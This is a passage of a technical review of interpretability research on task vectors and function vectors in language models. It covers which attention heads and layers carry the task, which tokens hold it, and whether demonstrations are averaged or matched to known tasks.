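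The vectors built from demonstrations and from instructions came mostly from different heads. The 20 heads with the largest effects for demonstrations and the 20 for instructions had seven in common in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, possibly because they carry different information. For some models, however, adding the same vector twice helped about as much, so part of the gain may come from adding a larger vector.

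### The same task in another format

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, kept the demonstrations and varied their format. They used seven relations, including antonyms, causes and effects, and plurals. They presented each one as English word pairs, word pairs in another language, and English multiple-choice questions, with 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B.

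The heads were ranked in two ways. One was by AIE, averaged over all formats. The other was by representational similarity analysis, which scores how much a head's output depends on the relation rather than the format. For each head, this analysis computes the cosine similarity between its outputs on every pair of the 1,050 prompts, then the rank correlation between these similarities and a table with a 1 for each pair that shares a relation and a 0 for every other pair. A head scores high if its outputs for an English antonym prompt and a multiple-choice antonym prompt are more similar than its outputs for an antonym prompt and a plural prompt. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) selected heads in a similar way. The sum of the top heads' outputs is called a concept vector.

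The two rankings had no heads in common in their top five in any model, and between zero and four in their top 20. In Llama 3.1 8B, they shared 28 of their top 100 heads, while random selection from the model's 1,024 heads would give about ten. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors built from word pairs were nearly orthogonal to those built from multiple-choice questions about the same relation. The letter answers in multiple-choice questions don't fully explain this difference, since the vectors still grouped by format when the questions asked for a word.

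To compare the effects of the two kinds of vector, Opiełka and colleagues wrote ambiguous prompts that demonstrated both antonyms and translation into French. For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B leaned towards French and gave the English antonym "sweet" only 2%. The researchers then added antonym vectors from each format and recorded which token gained most:

| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
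|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| French word pairs | "su", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector from French prompts promoted the beginnings of French antonyms, and the one from multiple-choice prompts promoted the bracket that comes before an answer letter. These results come from a single query, but across relations and models, function vectors generally had larger effects when the formats matched, while concept vectors were more consistent when the formats differed. Concept vectors from English prompts also pushed the model towards Spanish antonyms when the ambiguous prompt was in Spanish.

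On zero-shot prompts, however, concept vectors had almost no effect, so they fail the usual test for a task vector. They seem able to strengthen a task the prompt already suggests but not to start one. The researchers also took head averages from one format and patched them into shuffled prompts of another. The five heads with the largest effects always included at least one of the usual top five FV heads and never a concept-vector head. The effects were sizeable from French to English word pairs (up to 0.41) but tiny from English word pairs to multiple choice (0.02).

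These findings narrow the claim of portability. The templates and sentences in the original tests all called for a word next, and the antonym vector could supply one. The FV heads carry something closer to "give an English antonym as the next word" than to the general idea of opposites. The selection of concept heads required a single head to separate all seven relations, so it could miss a head that represents only antonyms.

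### Heads that name the task

Some heads do produce a similar signal for instructions and demonstrations. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found them by applying the output layer to each head's output separately. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the output of head 25 in layer 16 decodes to "cities" when the task is to name a capital, and to "companies" when the task is to name a product's maker. The researchers call a head a lexical task head if, on at least 10% of the prompts in a given style, at least one of its ten most probable words matches a list of words describing the task.

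Across 17 tasks, instructions and demonstrations shared an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads. These heads overlapped little with the top 20 FV heads. To test whether they affect behaviour, the researchers averaged the heads' outputs over one style of prompt, scaled the averages up and inserted them into zero-shot prompts. This recovered 10% to 90% of task performance, depending on the task, and averages from instructions worked about as well as averages from demonstrations. Averages from a related task, such as currencies instead of capitals, did not have this effect.

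The heads appear to guide other heads that retrieve the answer. When Yang, Li and colleagues strengthened the guiding heads, more of the retrieval heads decoded to the correct answer, and the model correctly answered some prompts it had previously got wrong. Misleading demonstrations had the opposite effect. Given "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". Prompts with the ambiguous example of the Hwasong-6 missile activated the heads for "company" less and those for "country" more.

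The criterion is lenient, since it requires only one matching word in ten, on one prompt in ten. The method also can't detect a head that represents the task in a form that doesn't decode to words. The patching results are stronger evidence than the labels. They show that heads largely outside the FV set can also cause the model to do a task, whereas concept-vector heads could not.

### Selecting heads without a causal search

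The causal search is expensive, since each of GPT-J's 448 heads needs its own run for every shuffled prompt. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, use a cheaper criterion: how far a head departs from its usual behaviour. From a large body of ordinary text, they estimate what each head normally adds at a given token, here the colon that precedes an answer. Its deviation on a task is

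r = (average output on the task's prompts) − (expected output at a colon)

They select the ten heads with the longest r. This takes one run per prompt and no shuffled demonstrations. The deviations themselves can also replace the heads' average outputs in the sum, which gives four combinations. In Gemma 2 2B, each scored as follows on 120 zero-shot queries per task:

| Task | High-AIE heads, average output | High-AIE heads, deviation | High-deviation heads, average output | High-deviation heads, deviation |
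|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 57% | 82% | 79% | 76% |
| Capital | 91% | 91% | 1% | 1% |
| Past tense | 47% | 87% | 96% | 93% |
| Language of a country | 27% | 40% | 40% | 37% |
| Currency | 7% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| English to French | 0% | 10% | 38% | 26% |

The first column shows the original method, which averages 38% over the six tasks. Using deviations with the same heads raises this to 58%. Selecting heads by deviation works well on some tasks but fails almost completely on capitals and currencies, so in this model it can't simply replace the causal search. However, the causal search ranks heads more noisily on antonyms, because Gemma already gives the correct answer a probability of 0.35 on shuffled prompts, which leaves less room for any head to raise it.

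The two selections had only two or three of their ten heads in common, yet both produced good vectors on antonyms. In GPT-J, the selections shared four to seven heads on three tasks and their vectors were about equally accurate, while vectors built from ten random heads scored 0–1%. The choice of heads therefore matters, but the heads with the highest AIE are not the only ones that can supply the task.

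Summing the heads' vectors in the last step of the original method also reduces performance. Across the Gemma tests, adding each head's vector at its own layer gave 57% on average, compared with 44% for adding one combined vector at a single layer.

Adler and colleagues found that in the much smaller GPT-2, the deviation vector for capitals made the model name a capital city on all 120 queries, but almost never the right one. The vector supplied the type of answer, but the model failed to connect it to the country in the query.

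### Heads that oppose the correct answer

Ranking by the highest AIE also leaves out any head that lowers the probability of the correct answer. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, looked for such heads in three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained four pairs of numbers, each labelled A or B by a hidden rule such as "A if the sum exceeds 7", and a fifth pair for the model to label. Among heads sensitive to the labels, Wang found "writers", which support the correct label, and "cancellers", which suppress it.

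Setting the cancellers' outputs to zero raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule type. In the smallest model, on one type of rule, removing the writers lowered the correct label's log-probability advantage by 0.25, and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Removing both left it almost unchanged, so testing the two groups only together would have hidden their opposite effects.

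The models were not good at the task. In that same case, accuracy rose from 54.6% to 61.4%, and guessing gives about 50%. Wang also chose the candidate heads by how directly their outputs favour one label over the other, so a causal search might select different heads. A head's role can also change with the task. One group of cancellers from the number task supported the correct answer on antonym prompts but still suppressed it on capital-city prompts.

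## Which layers and tokens hold the vector

Hendel and colleagues copy a hidden state at an intermediate layer, and Todd and colleagues add their function vector at one, but the two layer numbers do not measure the same thing. Three locations are easy to confuse:

- the writing layer, where attention heads add task information to the last token's hidden state
- the insertion layer, where putting a vector into a zero-shot run gives the highest accuracy
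- the readout layer, where the hidden state shows most clearly which task the prompt demonstrates

### Trying every layer

When Hendel and colleagues searched across layers, average accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in LLaMA 7B, 13B and 30B, although these models have 32, 40 and 60 layers. The same layer number is relatively earlier in a larger model. Layer 15, for example, is almost halfway through the 7B model but only a quarter of the way through the 30B model.

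This procedure extracts and inserts the vector at the same layer, so accuracy can fall for two reasons. At a very early layer, the state at the last arrow does not yet contain the task information from the demonstrations. At a very late layer, the copied state probably already encodes the dummy query's answer, and overwriting erases most of what the model has computed about the real query.

A function vector avoids the first problem because it is complete before insertion. Todd and colleagues added it about a third of the way through every model:

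| Model | Layers | Insertion layer | Share of depth | Location of most causal heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 28 | 9 | 32% | early-middle layers |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 44 | 15 | 34% | layers 10–20 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 11 | 34% | middle layers |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 14 | 35% | middle layers |
| Llama 2 70B | 80 | 26 | 33% | middle layers |

They used this fraction because it worked well in practice, so it is not the best fraction for each task. When they tried other layers, accuracy was highest in the early and middle layers and then dropped sharply, around layers 20–25 of 40 in Llama 2 13B and after layer 48 of 80 in Llama 2 70B. The largest models had the strongest effects and the steepest drops.

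### Why late insertion fails

The drop is informative because layers add to the hidden state without overwriting it. Suppose a researcher adds the function vector v after layer ℓ. The final hidden state is then

h′_final = h_final + v + Δ_ℓ

Here h_final is the final state without the insertion, and Δ_ℓ is the change that v causes in the outputs of all layers after ℓ. The term v is the same at every insertion layer, but adding the vector in late layers has almost no effect. If the vector worked by directly raising the probability of certain words, adding it after the last layer, where Δ_ℓ is zero, would work as well as adding it at layer 9. Most of its effect must therefore come from Δ_ℓ, so later layers have to combine the vector with the query to compute the answer.

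The changes in word probabilities support the same conclusion. With "South Africa" as the query, the vector for capitals raised the log-probability of "Pret", the start of "Pretoria", by 4.7. It raised the log-probabilities of "London" and "Moscow" by only 1.3 and 1.1, although both are among the top words when the vector is decoded directly.

Hidden states also tend to grow with depth, which could weaken the effect of a vector of fixed length. This may contribute to the drop, but alone it would more likely cause a gradual decline than a sharp one. Todd and colleagues also note a contrast with the vector arithmetic that Merullo and colleagues described, which works best in late layers and has little or no effect in early ones. One would expect this pattern from a vector that acts directly on the output words.

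### Where the heads write the vector

Three of GPT-J's ten FV heads are in layers 8, 12 and 24. An ordinary run therefore assembles the vector gradually, and one part arrives only four layers before the end, where inserting the whole vector would have very little effect. Inserting it at layer 9 gives the middle layers information they would normally receive later or not at all.

Todd and colleagues checked whether this change of timing matters by adding each head's average output at its own layer. In GPT-J, the results were about the same on most tasks, better on past tenses and worse on English to French. In the tests on Gemma 2 2B described earlier, adding the outputs separately worked clearly better, so how much combining them at one layer hurts performance seems to depend on the model.

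Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, located FV heads in 12 models with 6 to 48 layers, taking the top 2% of heads by causal effect. They compared these with induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Induction heads mostly appeared in early-middle layers and FV heads slightly deeper. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that FV heads may perform more abstract computations, though they call this speculative.

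### Where the task and the answer become readable

To measure how clearly a layer separates tasks, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, compare the spread of hidden states within each task to the distance between tasks. They call the result task-distance normalized variance (TDNV):

TDNV = Σ_{t≠t′} (var_t + var_t′) / (2‖h̄_t − h̄_t′‖²)

h̄_t is the average hidden state of the last token over prompts for task t, and var_t is the mean squared distance of the states from that average. If two tasks have variances of 4 and 6 and the squared distance between their averages is 20, the fraction is 10/40, or 0.25. A low TDNV means that each task's states form a tight cluster far from those of other tasks.

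The researchers used five letter tasks and five list tasks, with 100 prompts per task and 15 demonstrations per prompt. TDNV fell through the early layers and rose again in the later ones in Llama 3, Pythia, GPT-J, DeepSeek-Coder and Mamba, a language model that does not use attention. In DeepSeek-Coder 7B, the layer with the lowest TDNV, where the task was easiest to read out, was also the best layer for inserting a task vector. In the layers after it, the correct answer became increasingly readable when the researchers applied the model's output layer to the hidden state.

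The gap between inserting a vector and reading the answer can be much larger. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested 12 tasks on base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B (32 layers each) and Gemma 2 9B (42 layers). Nadaf calls the inserted vectors function vectors, but each is the difference between average hidden states with and without demonstrations, rather than a vector built from selected attention heads. Nadaf counts the answer as readable at a layer if it is among the ten most probable words for at least 10% of queries.

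| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (32 layers) | Best insertion layer (average) | Answer first readable |
|---|---|---|
| Present to past tense | 13.8 | 24 |
| Country to capital | 5.2 | 30 |

Nadaf concludes that the vector starts a process that takes many layers to complete, which fits the late-layer drop. But some of the gap may come from the measurements. Insertion counts as successful if the answer appears anywhere in a short continuation, usually up to five tokens, while the readout covers only the next token. If the model writes "the city of Cairo", the answer counts only under the first measure.

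The insertion layers are also hard to compare with those of Todd and colleagues, because Nadaf's zero-shot prompts name the task, as in "The opposite of X is". The vector may therefore need to add less information about the task, which could be why early layers work. Nadaf describes the best layers as 2 to 8, but the averages for some tasks are higher, including 11.0 for antonyms in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B.

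### The token before the answer

All these experiments concern the prompt's last token. Li and colleagues tested whether other tokens also hold usable task vectors, using the Gemma 3 models and the 14 simple tasks described earlier. They repeated the tests on Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They also used ten tasks with longer outputs, such as reversing a list, and six that combined different tasks in one answer.

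Each demonstration had the form "Q: hot", then "A: cold" on a new line. The researchers copied hidden states from the "Q", its colon, the line break, the "A" and its colon, and inserted each one at the matching token of a zero-shot prompt. They searched for the best layer separately for each token. Only the colon after "A", which directly precedes the answer, worked reliably. The other tokens scored close to zero on most tasks. They did better on a few, such as choosing the first item of a list, probably because the answer sometimes begins with the same token as the input.

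The best layers were in the middle of every model. In Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, layer 29 was most often the best. The search covered only every sixth layer in this model, so the true best layer could be a few layers away.

#### Recognising a task without triggering it

A classifier could identify the task from many tokens whose hidden states had little effect when inserted. Li and colleagues then trained a classifier only on these ineffective tokens and tested it on the colon before the answer. It identified every task outside the list operations correctly, and list operations about 75–81% of the time, against 3% by chance. So both kinds of token hold much of the same information about the task, but the colon must also hold something that makes the model act on that information.

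The hidden state of the colon after "Q", which comes before the query, had little effect when inserted at the same position, but it restored part of the performance on some tasks when inserted at the colon before the answer. In Qwen3, a vector taken from the final colon also worked when inserted at several other tokens. Which token is best to copy from is therefore a separate question from where insertion can work, as it is for layers.

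#### How the vector changes with more demonstrations

The researchers extracted vectors after 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 demonstrations. In Gemma 3, vectors for the same task generally varied less and became shorter as the number of demonstrations grew. Tasks differed in how quickly this happened, and for some the length first rose and then fell. But in some Qwen3 models, both the variation and the length tended to increase instead. The researchers also checked the best layer for a subset of tasks and found that it barely depended on the number of demonstrations.

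This improvement is visible only at certain tokens. A usable vector appears at the colon before one answer, is largely absent from the tokens of the next question, and reappears at the colon before the next answer. Li and colleagues therefore call these representations "just-in-time".

#### Answers with several parts

One of the combined tasks asks for an antonym, a capital and a French translation, so "upper, Greece, artists" becomes "lower, Athens, artistes". The vector taken from the colon generally made the model do only the first part. On some longer tasks that repeat one operation or rearrange a whole list, it also helped the model produce the rest of the output.

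For the combined tasks, Li and colleagues looked for representations of the later parts at the commas in the answer. They copied hidden states from these commas in prompts with demonstrations to the matching commas in zero-shot runs. Accuracy on the next part was 20–46%, depending on the model, and almost zero on any parts after that. When they copied states from the colon to the commas, accuracy was below 0.5%. Each comma evidently holds much of what the model needs for the next part, but accuracy was still lower than with single-task vectors. They suggest that the full representation of a later part is spread over the colon and the commas.

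The token results also held for function vectors in Qwen3. Adding function vectors failed in Gemma 3 even with up to 80 heads, chosen separately for each task. Nadaf's vectors worked to some extent on all 12 tasks in the older Gemma 2 9B, with a tuned multiplier of 0.5 to 5. This fits the suspicion that the vectors were too small for Gemma 3's hidden states, but both the models and the vectors differ.

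#### Labels that stay with the demonstrations

Classification with invented labels can leave the information even more spread out. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) gave models sentences labelled with words such as "foo" and "bar", whose meanings depend only on the prompt. In Qwen3 4B, which has 36 layers, about 20 heads in layers 10–23 copy each sentence's class to the label that follows it. Heads in upper layers then match the query's class against these labels and copy the right one to the final arrow.

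To test this, they swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt, which reverses the correct answer. They then took the information that attention heads in layers 21–29 copy from the label tokens and transferred it into a run on the original prompt. This produced 86% of the full swap's effect. The final arrow was therefore still getting the labels from the demonstrations 58–81% of the way through the model. A hidden state copied from the arrow at an earlier layer would probably not yet contain the rule that links classes to labels.

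### Choosing where to extract

For a task with one short answer, the best place to start is the token directly before the answer, such as an arrow or a colon. If the answer has several independent parts, each part may need its own vector, taken from the separator before it. How well a classifier recognises the task from a token is a poor guide to which token to use.

The middle layers are a reasonable place to search for a hidden state to copy. For a function vector, a reasonable starting point is a third of the way through the layers, and the heads should be chosen by a causal search rather than by guessing their depth. The layer where the answer becomes readable is usually too late for either method. TDNV can narrow the search without an insertion test at every layer, but it requires prompts from several tasks, and its minimum may depend on the tasks chosen.

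The final choice of layer still needs separate labelled queries. Kwon and colleagues used 32 labelled examples to choose the layer for the replaced-state and function-vector methods in their comparison. With 32 examples, each answer changes accuracy by about three percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring layers are mostly noise. A layer in the middle of a broad range that works well is therefore safer than an isolated peak.

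## How the demonstrations are combined into one vector

An antonym prompt might demonstrate the task with ten word pairs, but by the middle layers a single vector at the last arrow can replace them all. There are two main accounts of how the model combines the pairs into this vector. In the averaging account, the vector is a weighted sum of the demonstrations and works like one demonstration that represents the rest. In the retrieval account, the model already has a vector for each task it learned in training, and the demonstrations move the hidden state towards one of them. Averaging could work for a mapping that was not in the training data, while retrieval requires one the model has already learned, so the accounts roughly correspond to task learning and task recognition, respectively.

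### The vector as an average demonstration

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* derives the averaging account for a much simpler model than a real language model. The simpler model has no MLPs, and its attention is linear, so heads use their attention scores directly instead of turning them into weights that sum to one.

The task is random linear regression. For each prompt, the researchers draw a new d × d matrix W, and every output is y = Wx. The model receives n demonstrations and must predict the output for a new input. Since W changes with every prompt, memorising particular tasks can't help.

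Each demonstration takes up three tokens, to imitate "hot → cold". A token is a list of 2d numbers, with the first half for inputs and the second half for outputs:

input: (x, 0)  arrow: (0, 0)  output: (0, y)

The arrow starts out empty, so anything it holds later must come from other tokens.

The researchers then look for critical points of the training loss, which are settings of the weights where the gradient vanishes and training could settle. They find critical points at which the first layer uses the tokens' positions to do three things:

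1. Concatenation: it mixes each input token with its output token, so that both hold the pair (x, y).
2. Self-magnification: it multiplies each arrow's state by a constant and adds the result back. In the first layer this has no effect, because the arrows are still empty.
3. Task vector formation: it adds a weighted sum of all the demonstrations to each arrow.

After this layer, an arrow holds

z = (α₁Xβ, α₂Yβ)

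The columns of X and Y are the demonstrated inputs and outputs. β is a list of n weights, one for each demonstration, and α₁ and α₂ scale the two halves. Each arrow has its own β, so different arrows hold different mixtures. Later layers estimate W from the pairs in steps equivalent to gradient descent.

#### An example with two demonstrations

Let d = 2, and let W double the first number and triple the second. The demonstrations are (1, 0) → (2, 0) and (0, 1) → (0, 3), with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and α₁ and α₂ are both 1. The two halves of the vector are

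Xβ = 0.4 · (1, 0) + 0.6 · (0, 1) = (0.4, 0.6)
Yβ = 0.4 · (2, 0) + 0.6 · (0, 3) = (0.8, 1.8)

Doubling 0.4 gives 0.8, and tripling 0.6 gives 1.8. The vector is therefore a correct demonstration of the same task, (0.4, 0.6) → (0.8, 1.8), although this pair never appeared in the prompt. This works for any weights because the task is linear: W(Xβ) = (WX)β = Yβ.

Inserting the vector into a prompt with only a query q gives the next layer one demonstration. Up to a constant, one step of gradient descent then predicts Yβ multiplied by the dot product of Xβ and q. For q = (1, 1), the prediction is (0.8, 1.8), but the correct answer is (2, 3). The same step with both original demonstrations gives (2, 3). With the vector, the prediction for any query is a multiple of (0.8, 1.8), so one vector cannot represent every linear task.

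#### Why training would produce such a vector

In this model, the vector does not improve predictions by itself. The researchers trained small models on prompts with and without arrows, using 40 random starts for each setting, and the best losses were practically the same. This makes sense because the concatenated tokens already contain every pair, and a weighted sum of them adds no information.

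The vector becomes useful when training randomly erases tokens, a technique called dropout. If dropout erases both tokens that hold the pair (1, 0) → (2, 0), the other demonstration doesn't show what happens to the first number, but the arrow still holds 0.4 of the missing pair. The researchers prove that under token dropout the loss does depend on β, and that the best weights are spread across the demonstrations. If tokens can attend only to earlier ones, as in most language models, later demonstrations get larger weights in the analysis.

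Developers do not always train large language models with dropout. The researchers suggest that position encodings and normalisation disturb hidden states in a similar way, but the proof does not cover this.

They also reproduced the insertion experiment in their small linear models. The error with the vector closely followed the error with one real demonstration. However, this test used only matrices W whose outputs all lie along one line, which is the case where a single demonstration can be enough.

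### Signs of averaging in real models

The researchers looked for the same steps in Llama by computing the saliency of each attention link. Saliency is the link's attention weight times the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, taken as an absolute value and summed over heads. It is high where the model attends strongly and a small change in attention would noticeably affect the answer.

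At layer 10, each output token drew mainly on its own input-output pair, which resembles concatenation. At layer 12, the last arrow drew on the outputs of all the demonstrations, which resembles the weighted sum. Inserting a task vector worked best at the next layer, layer 13. Jiang and colleagues describe a similar progression, followed in deep layers by links between the query and the final token. Three researchers worked on both papers, so the two findings are not fully independent.

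The weights also look roughly as predicted. When the researchers altered one demonstration at a time, changing a later one moved the extracted vector further than changing an earlier one, and the pattern closely matched the weights from the dropout analysis. Jiang and colleagues found that errors in later demonstrations blurred each task's cluster of hidden states more than errors in earlier ones. More demonstrations made the clusters tighter, as expected of an average, where the quirks of single examples partly cancel out.

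These results are better evidence of where the vector's information comes from than of what form it takes, because any method of combining demonstrations has to collect information from them before the vector can work. Later demonstrations might also have more influence because many attention heads attend more to nearby tokens.

In Llama 13B, vectors made from ten demonstrations did much better than a single real demonstration on translation (74% against 58%) and on grammar and word forms (85% against 56%), and about as well on knowledge tasks (69% against 70%). A vector that worked like one typical demonstration should have done about as well as one on all three. The results are still compatible with averaging, because an average of ten examples could well beat one example, which may be unusual or fit several tasks.

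#### Demonstrations that depend on earlier ones

The simplest form of averaging would encode each demonstration separately and then add the results. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is enough in Gemma 2 2B. They cut attention links between chosen tokens by replacing the information on each link with activations from a prompt of random words.

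They first kept only the links that simple averaging needs: from each input to its own output, from each output to the last separator, and from the query to the last separator. The model kept at least 85% of its normal accuracy on copying, past tenses and matching people to sports, but less than 60% on capital cities and capitalisation. Restoring some links between demonstrations, from input to input or output to output, brought every task to at least 90% with ten demonstrations.

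On some tasks, later demonstrations already contain information from earlier ones when the model combines them. This information moves between demonstrations mostly in the lower half of the network. The model combines the demonstrations mostly in the middle and upper layers, where many of the links from outputs to the last separator run through FV heads. The links between demonstrations mattered more when the examples could fit either of two tasks. Averaging can still describe this process if the sum is over hidden states rather than separate word pairs, but the weights then no longer measure what each pair contributes by itself.

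Bakalova and colleagues also replaced the information on the links with information from other valid demonstrations of the same task, and accuracy did not fall. They conclude that these links carry information about the task rather than particular words. This result is consistent with averaging, since different correct demonstrations would also average to a usable vector.

#### What does not carry over from the linear model

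The conjecture in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* has become less specific. The June 2025 version called it the "Linear Combination Conjecture" and described the vector as a single demonstration formed by a linear combination of the original ones. The version for the 2026 ICLR conference calls it "Task Vectors as Representative Demonstrations" and describes the vector as encoding a demonstration "distilled from the original ones". The conjecture no longer requires a linear sum, which is sensible given how much simpler the linear model is than a large language model.

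In the linear model, every arrow can attend to the whole prompt and contributes equally to the prediction, whereas in a language model only the last arrow comes after all the demonstrations and can attend to them all. With four demonstrations, replacing the states of all the arrows in Llama 13B, rather than just the last one's, raised average accuracy only from 84.7% to 85.6%. In Gemma 2, cutting the links through all the earlier separators did little harm.

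Another simplification is the assumption that inputs and outputs start in separate halves of the hidden state. The researchers can drop it if the hidden state has enough room for the first layer to move one of them. They also use the split to explain why some task vectors decode to possible answers. If part of the vector is a sum of outputs, GPT-J's vector for gerunds should decode to gerunds, and it does. But this does not explain why LLaMA's vector for French to English decodes to "translate", a word that appeared in none of the demonstrations.

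The nonlinear parts of a real transformer may matter less than expected. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (Yang et al., 2026) reports that later layers transform inserted vectors in a largely linear way. These layers mostly rotate vectors inserted early towards directions that favour the relevant labels, and mostly change the length of vectors inserted late. But this finding concerns what happens after insertion and provides little evidence about how the demonstrations form the vector.

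### Moving towards a known task

In random regression, a model has no familiar task to recognise. To study recognition, Yan, Yang and Zhong (*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, 2026) trained small transformers on fixed sets of tasks. The tasks involved rolls of biased dice, linear regression, and Markov chains, which are sequences where each symbol's probability depends on the previous symbol.

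In the dice experiment, each task is a die with its own probabilities for the six faces. A training sequence contains rolls of one die, and the model has to predict the next roll without knowing which die it is. The vector θ_k for die k is the average hidden state after a long sequence of its rolls, minus the average over all dice. The retrieval account says that the hidden state h_t after t rolls is approximately

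h_t ≈ μ_t + Σ_k β_{t,k} θ_k + ν_{s_t}

μ_t is the overall average at that position, and ν_{s_t} represents the latest roll. The coefficients β_{t,k} are non-negative and sum to one. There is one for each known task, whereas the averaging account has one for each demonstration. In the strongest form of the account, β_{t,k} is also the probability that the sequence comes from die k, given the rolls so far.

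Suppose there are three dice, equally common in training. Die A shows a six half the time, and dice B and C a quarter of the time. Before any rolls, the coefficients are all 1/3. They then change as follows if every roll is a six:

| Sixes rolled | Die A | Die B | Die C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

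The three task vectors form the corners of a triangle. The hidden state starts at the centre and moves towards the corner for die A as evidence accumulates.

With three training tasks, the measured coefficients closely followed the correct probabilities in all three experiments. Yan and colleagues then set the coefficients to random values and checked whether the model's predictions matched the new mixture. For Markov chains, the divergence between the predictions and the mixture fell from 0.23 to 0.06. When they kept the same plane but swapped or relabelled the corners, the divergence was still 0.14 to 0.20, so each corner has to represent the right task. They also prove that two more transformer layers are enough to turn such a hidden state into the ideal prediction. The proof shows that a transformer could work this way, but not that training always produces this solution.

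The formula fits best in the middle layers. In the last two layers of the Markov model, it explained only about 52–60% of the variation in hidden states, because the representation of the current symbol depended on the task there.

The data also have to allow a compact summary. In another experiment, the researchers hid a balanced string of brackets among random symbols. At positions that required matching distant brackets, the task and the last few brackets explained almost none of the variation, and the states did not settle into stable task vectors.

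#### How the variety of training tasks matters

Yan and colleagues prove that when new tasks vary in many more directions than the known task vectors span, a model that makes accurate predictions on them must use hidden states outside their span. Similarly, the mixtures of three dice form only a triangle, so most other dice cannot be written as a mixture of those three.

To see when models learn to do this, they drew 90% of the training sequences from three common tasks and 10% from a pool of up to 1,024 rare ones. When the pool was small, the models treated every sequence as if it came from a known task, even when it did not. When the pool was large, the models began to use statistics from the sequence itself, such as how often each face had come up, and their predictions on new tasks improved.

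In the Markov experiment with the standard model, this change came at roughly 150 rare tasks. The number of tasks mattered because each rare task received a smaller share of the training data as the pool grew. When the researchers kept that share constant, the model continued to rely on known tasks even with 256 rare ones, the largest number this test allowed. Making the model wider delayed the change but did not prevent it: it came at about 30 rare tasks with a width of 32 and at almost 400 with a width of 512. Models therefore seem to memorise a task when they see it often enough and otherwise learn a method that also works on new tasks.

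The two methods use different parts of the hidden state. At high diversity, hidden states for new tasks were nearly orthogonal to the space of common tasks. Near-orthogonality alone means little, since random directions in a space of 128 dimensions are usually almost orthogonal. Yan and colleagues therefore suppressed either the space of common tasks or a few directions outside it, which they had selected for their effect on rare tasks. They measured how much of the improvement from context was lost:

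| Data | Common-task space suppressed: common tasks | Common-task space suppressed: new tasks | Outside directions suppressed: common tasks | Outside directions suppressed: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Losses can exceed 100% because the researchers subtracted more than the full component. Suppressing random directions caused losses of only 2–3% on new tasks. These figures are averages over middle layers, and the separation was often less clear in the earliest and last layers.

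In the later layers of the dice model, the outside directions mostly encoded how often each face had come up so far. In the regression model, they encoded a prediction based on the pairs seen so far. Both quantities summarise the examples in the context, much as in the averaging account. The same network can therefore retrieve common tasks and combine examples for new ones.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks in 12 language models

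Yan and colleagues looked for the same geometry in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They took 12 familiar word tasks from Todd and colleagues, such as antonyms and English-to-French translation, and made an unnatural variant of each, for example by asking for the input's first letter, writing the input twice or spelling the answer backwards. Each prompt contained 20 demonstrations.

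They built a space from the vectors of the 12 familiar tasks and computed R², the share of the variation in hidden states that this space explains. They used new prompts and reported the layer where R² for familiar tasks was highest. As a control, they also used ordinary prose with no task. R² can be slightly negative when the fit is worse than using the average state. Five of the models scored as follows:

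| Model | Layer, as share of depth | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Ordinary prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54% | 0.67 | −0.05 | −0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 56% | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 0.55 | 0.04 | −0.07 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 53% | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

In 11 of the 12 models, the hidden states for familiar tasks approached those tasks' vectors, while those for unfamiliar tasks stayed nearly orthogonal to the space. In a separate test with five familiar tasks, the largest coefficient matched the right task about as often as chance after one demonstration and at least 97% of the time after four. By the query, the right task's coefficient averaged 0.94–0.96. For unfamiliar tasks, the largest coefficient reached only 0.37–0.51, so their hidden states did not converge to any familiar task's vector.

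Gemma 3 4B is the exception. Its hidden states share a large common direction whatever the input, so even prose scores 0.38. Subtracting this baseline leaves almost nothing for unfamiliar tasks, as elsewhere, but only 0.32 for familiar ones, compared with 0.47–0.79 in the other models. Its paths for unfamiliar tasks also did not separate from the plane of the known task vectors. Gemma 3 4B had the highest median accuracy of the 12 models, so poor in-context learning doesn't explain the unclear geometry. It was also the only multimodal model, but the researchers don't say why its geometry differs.

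### Where the accounts differ

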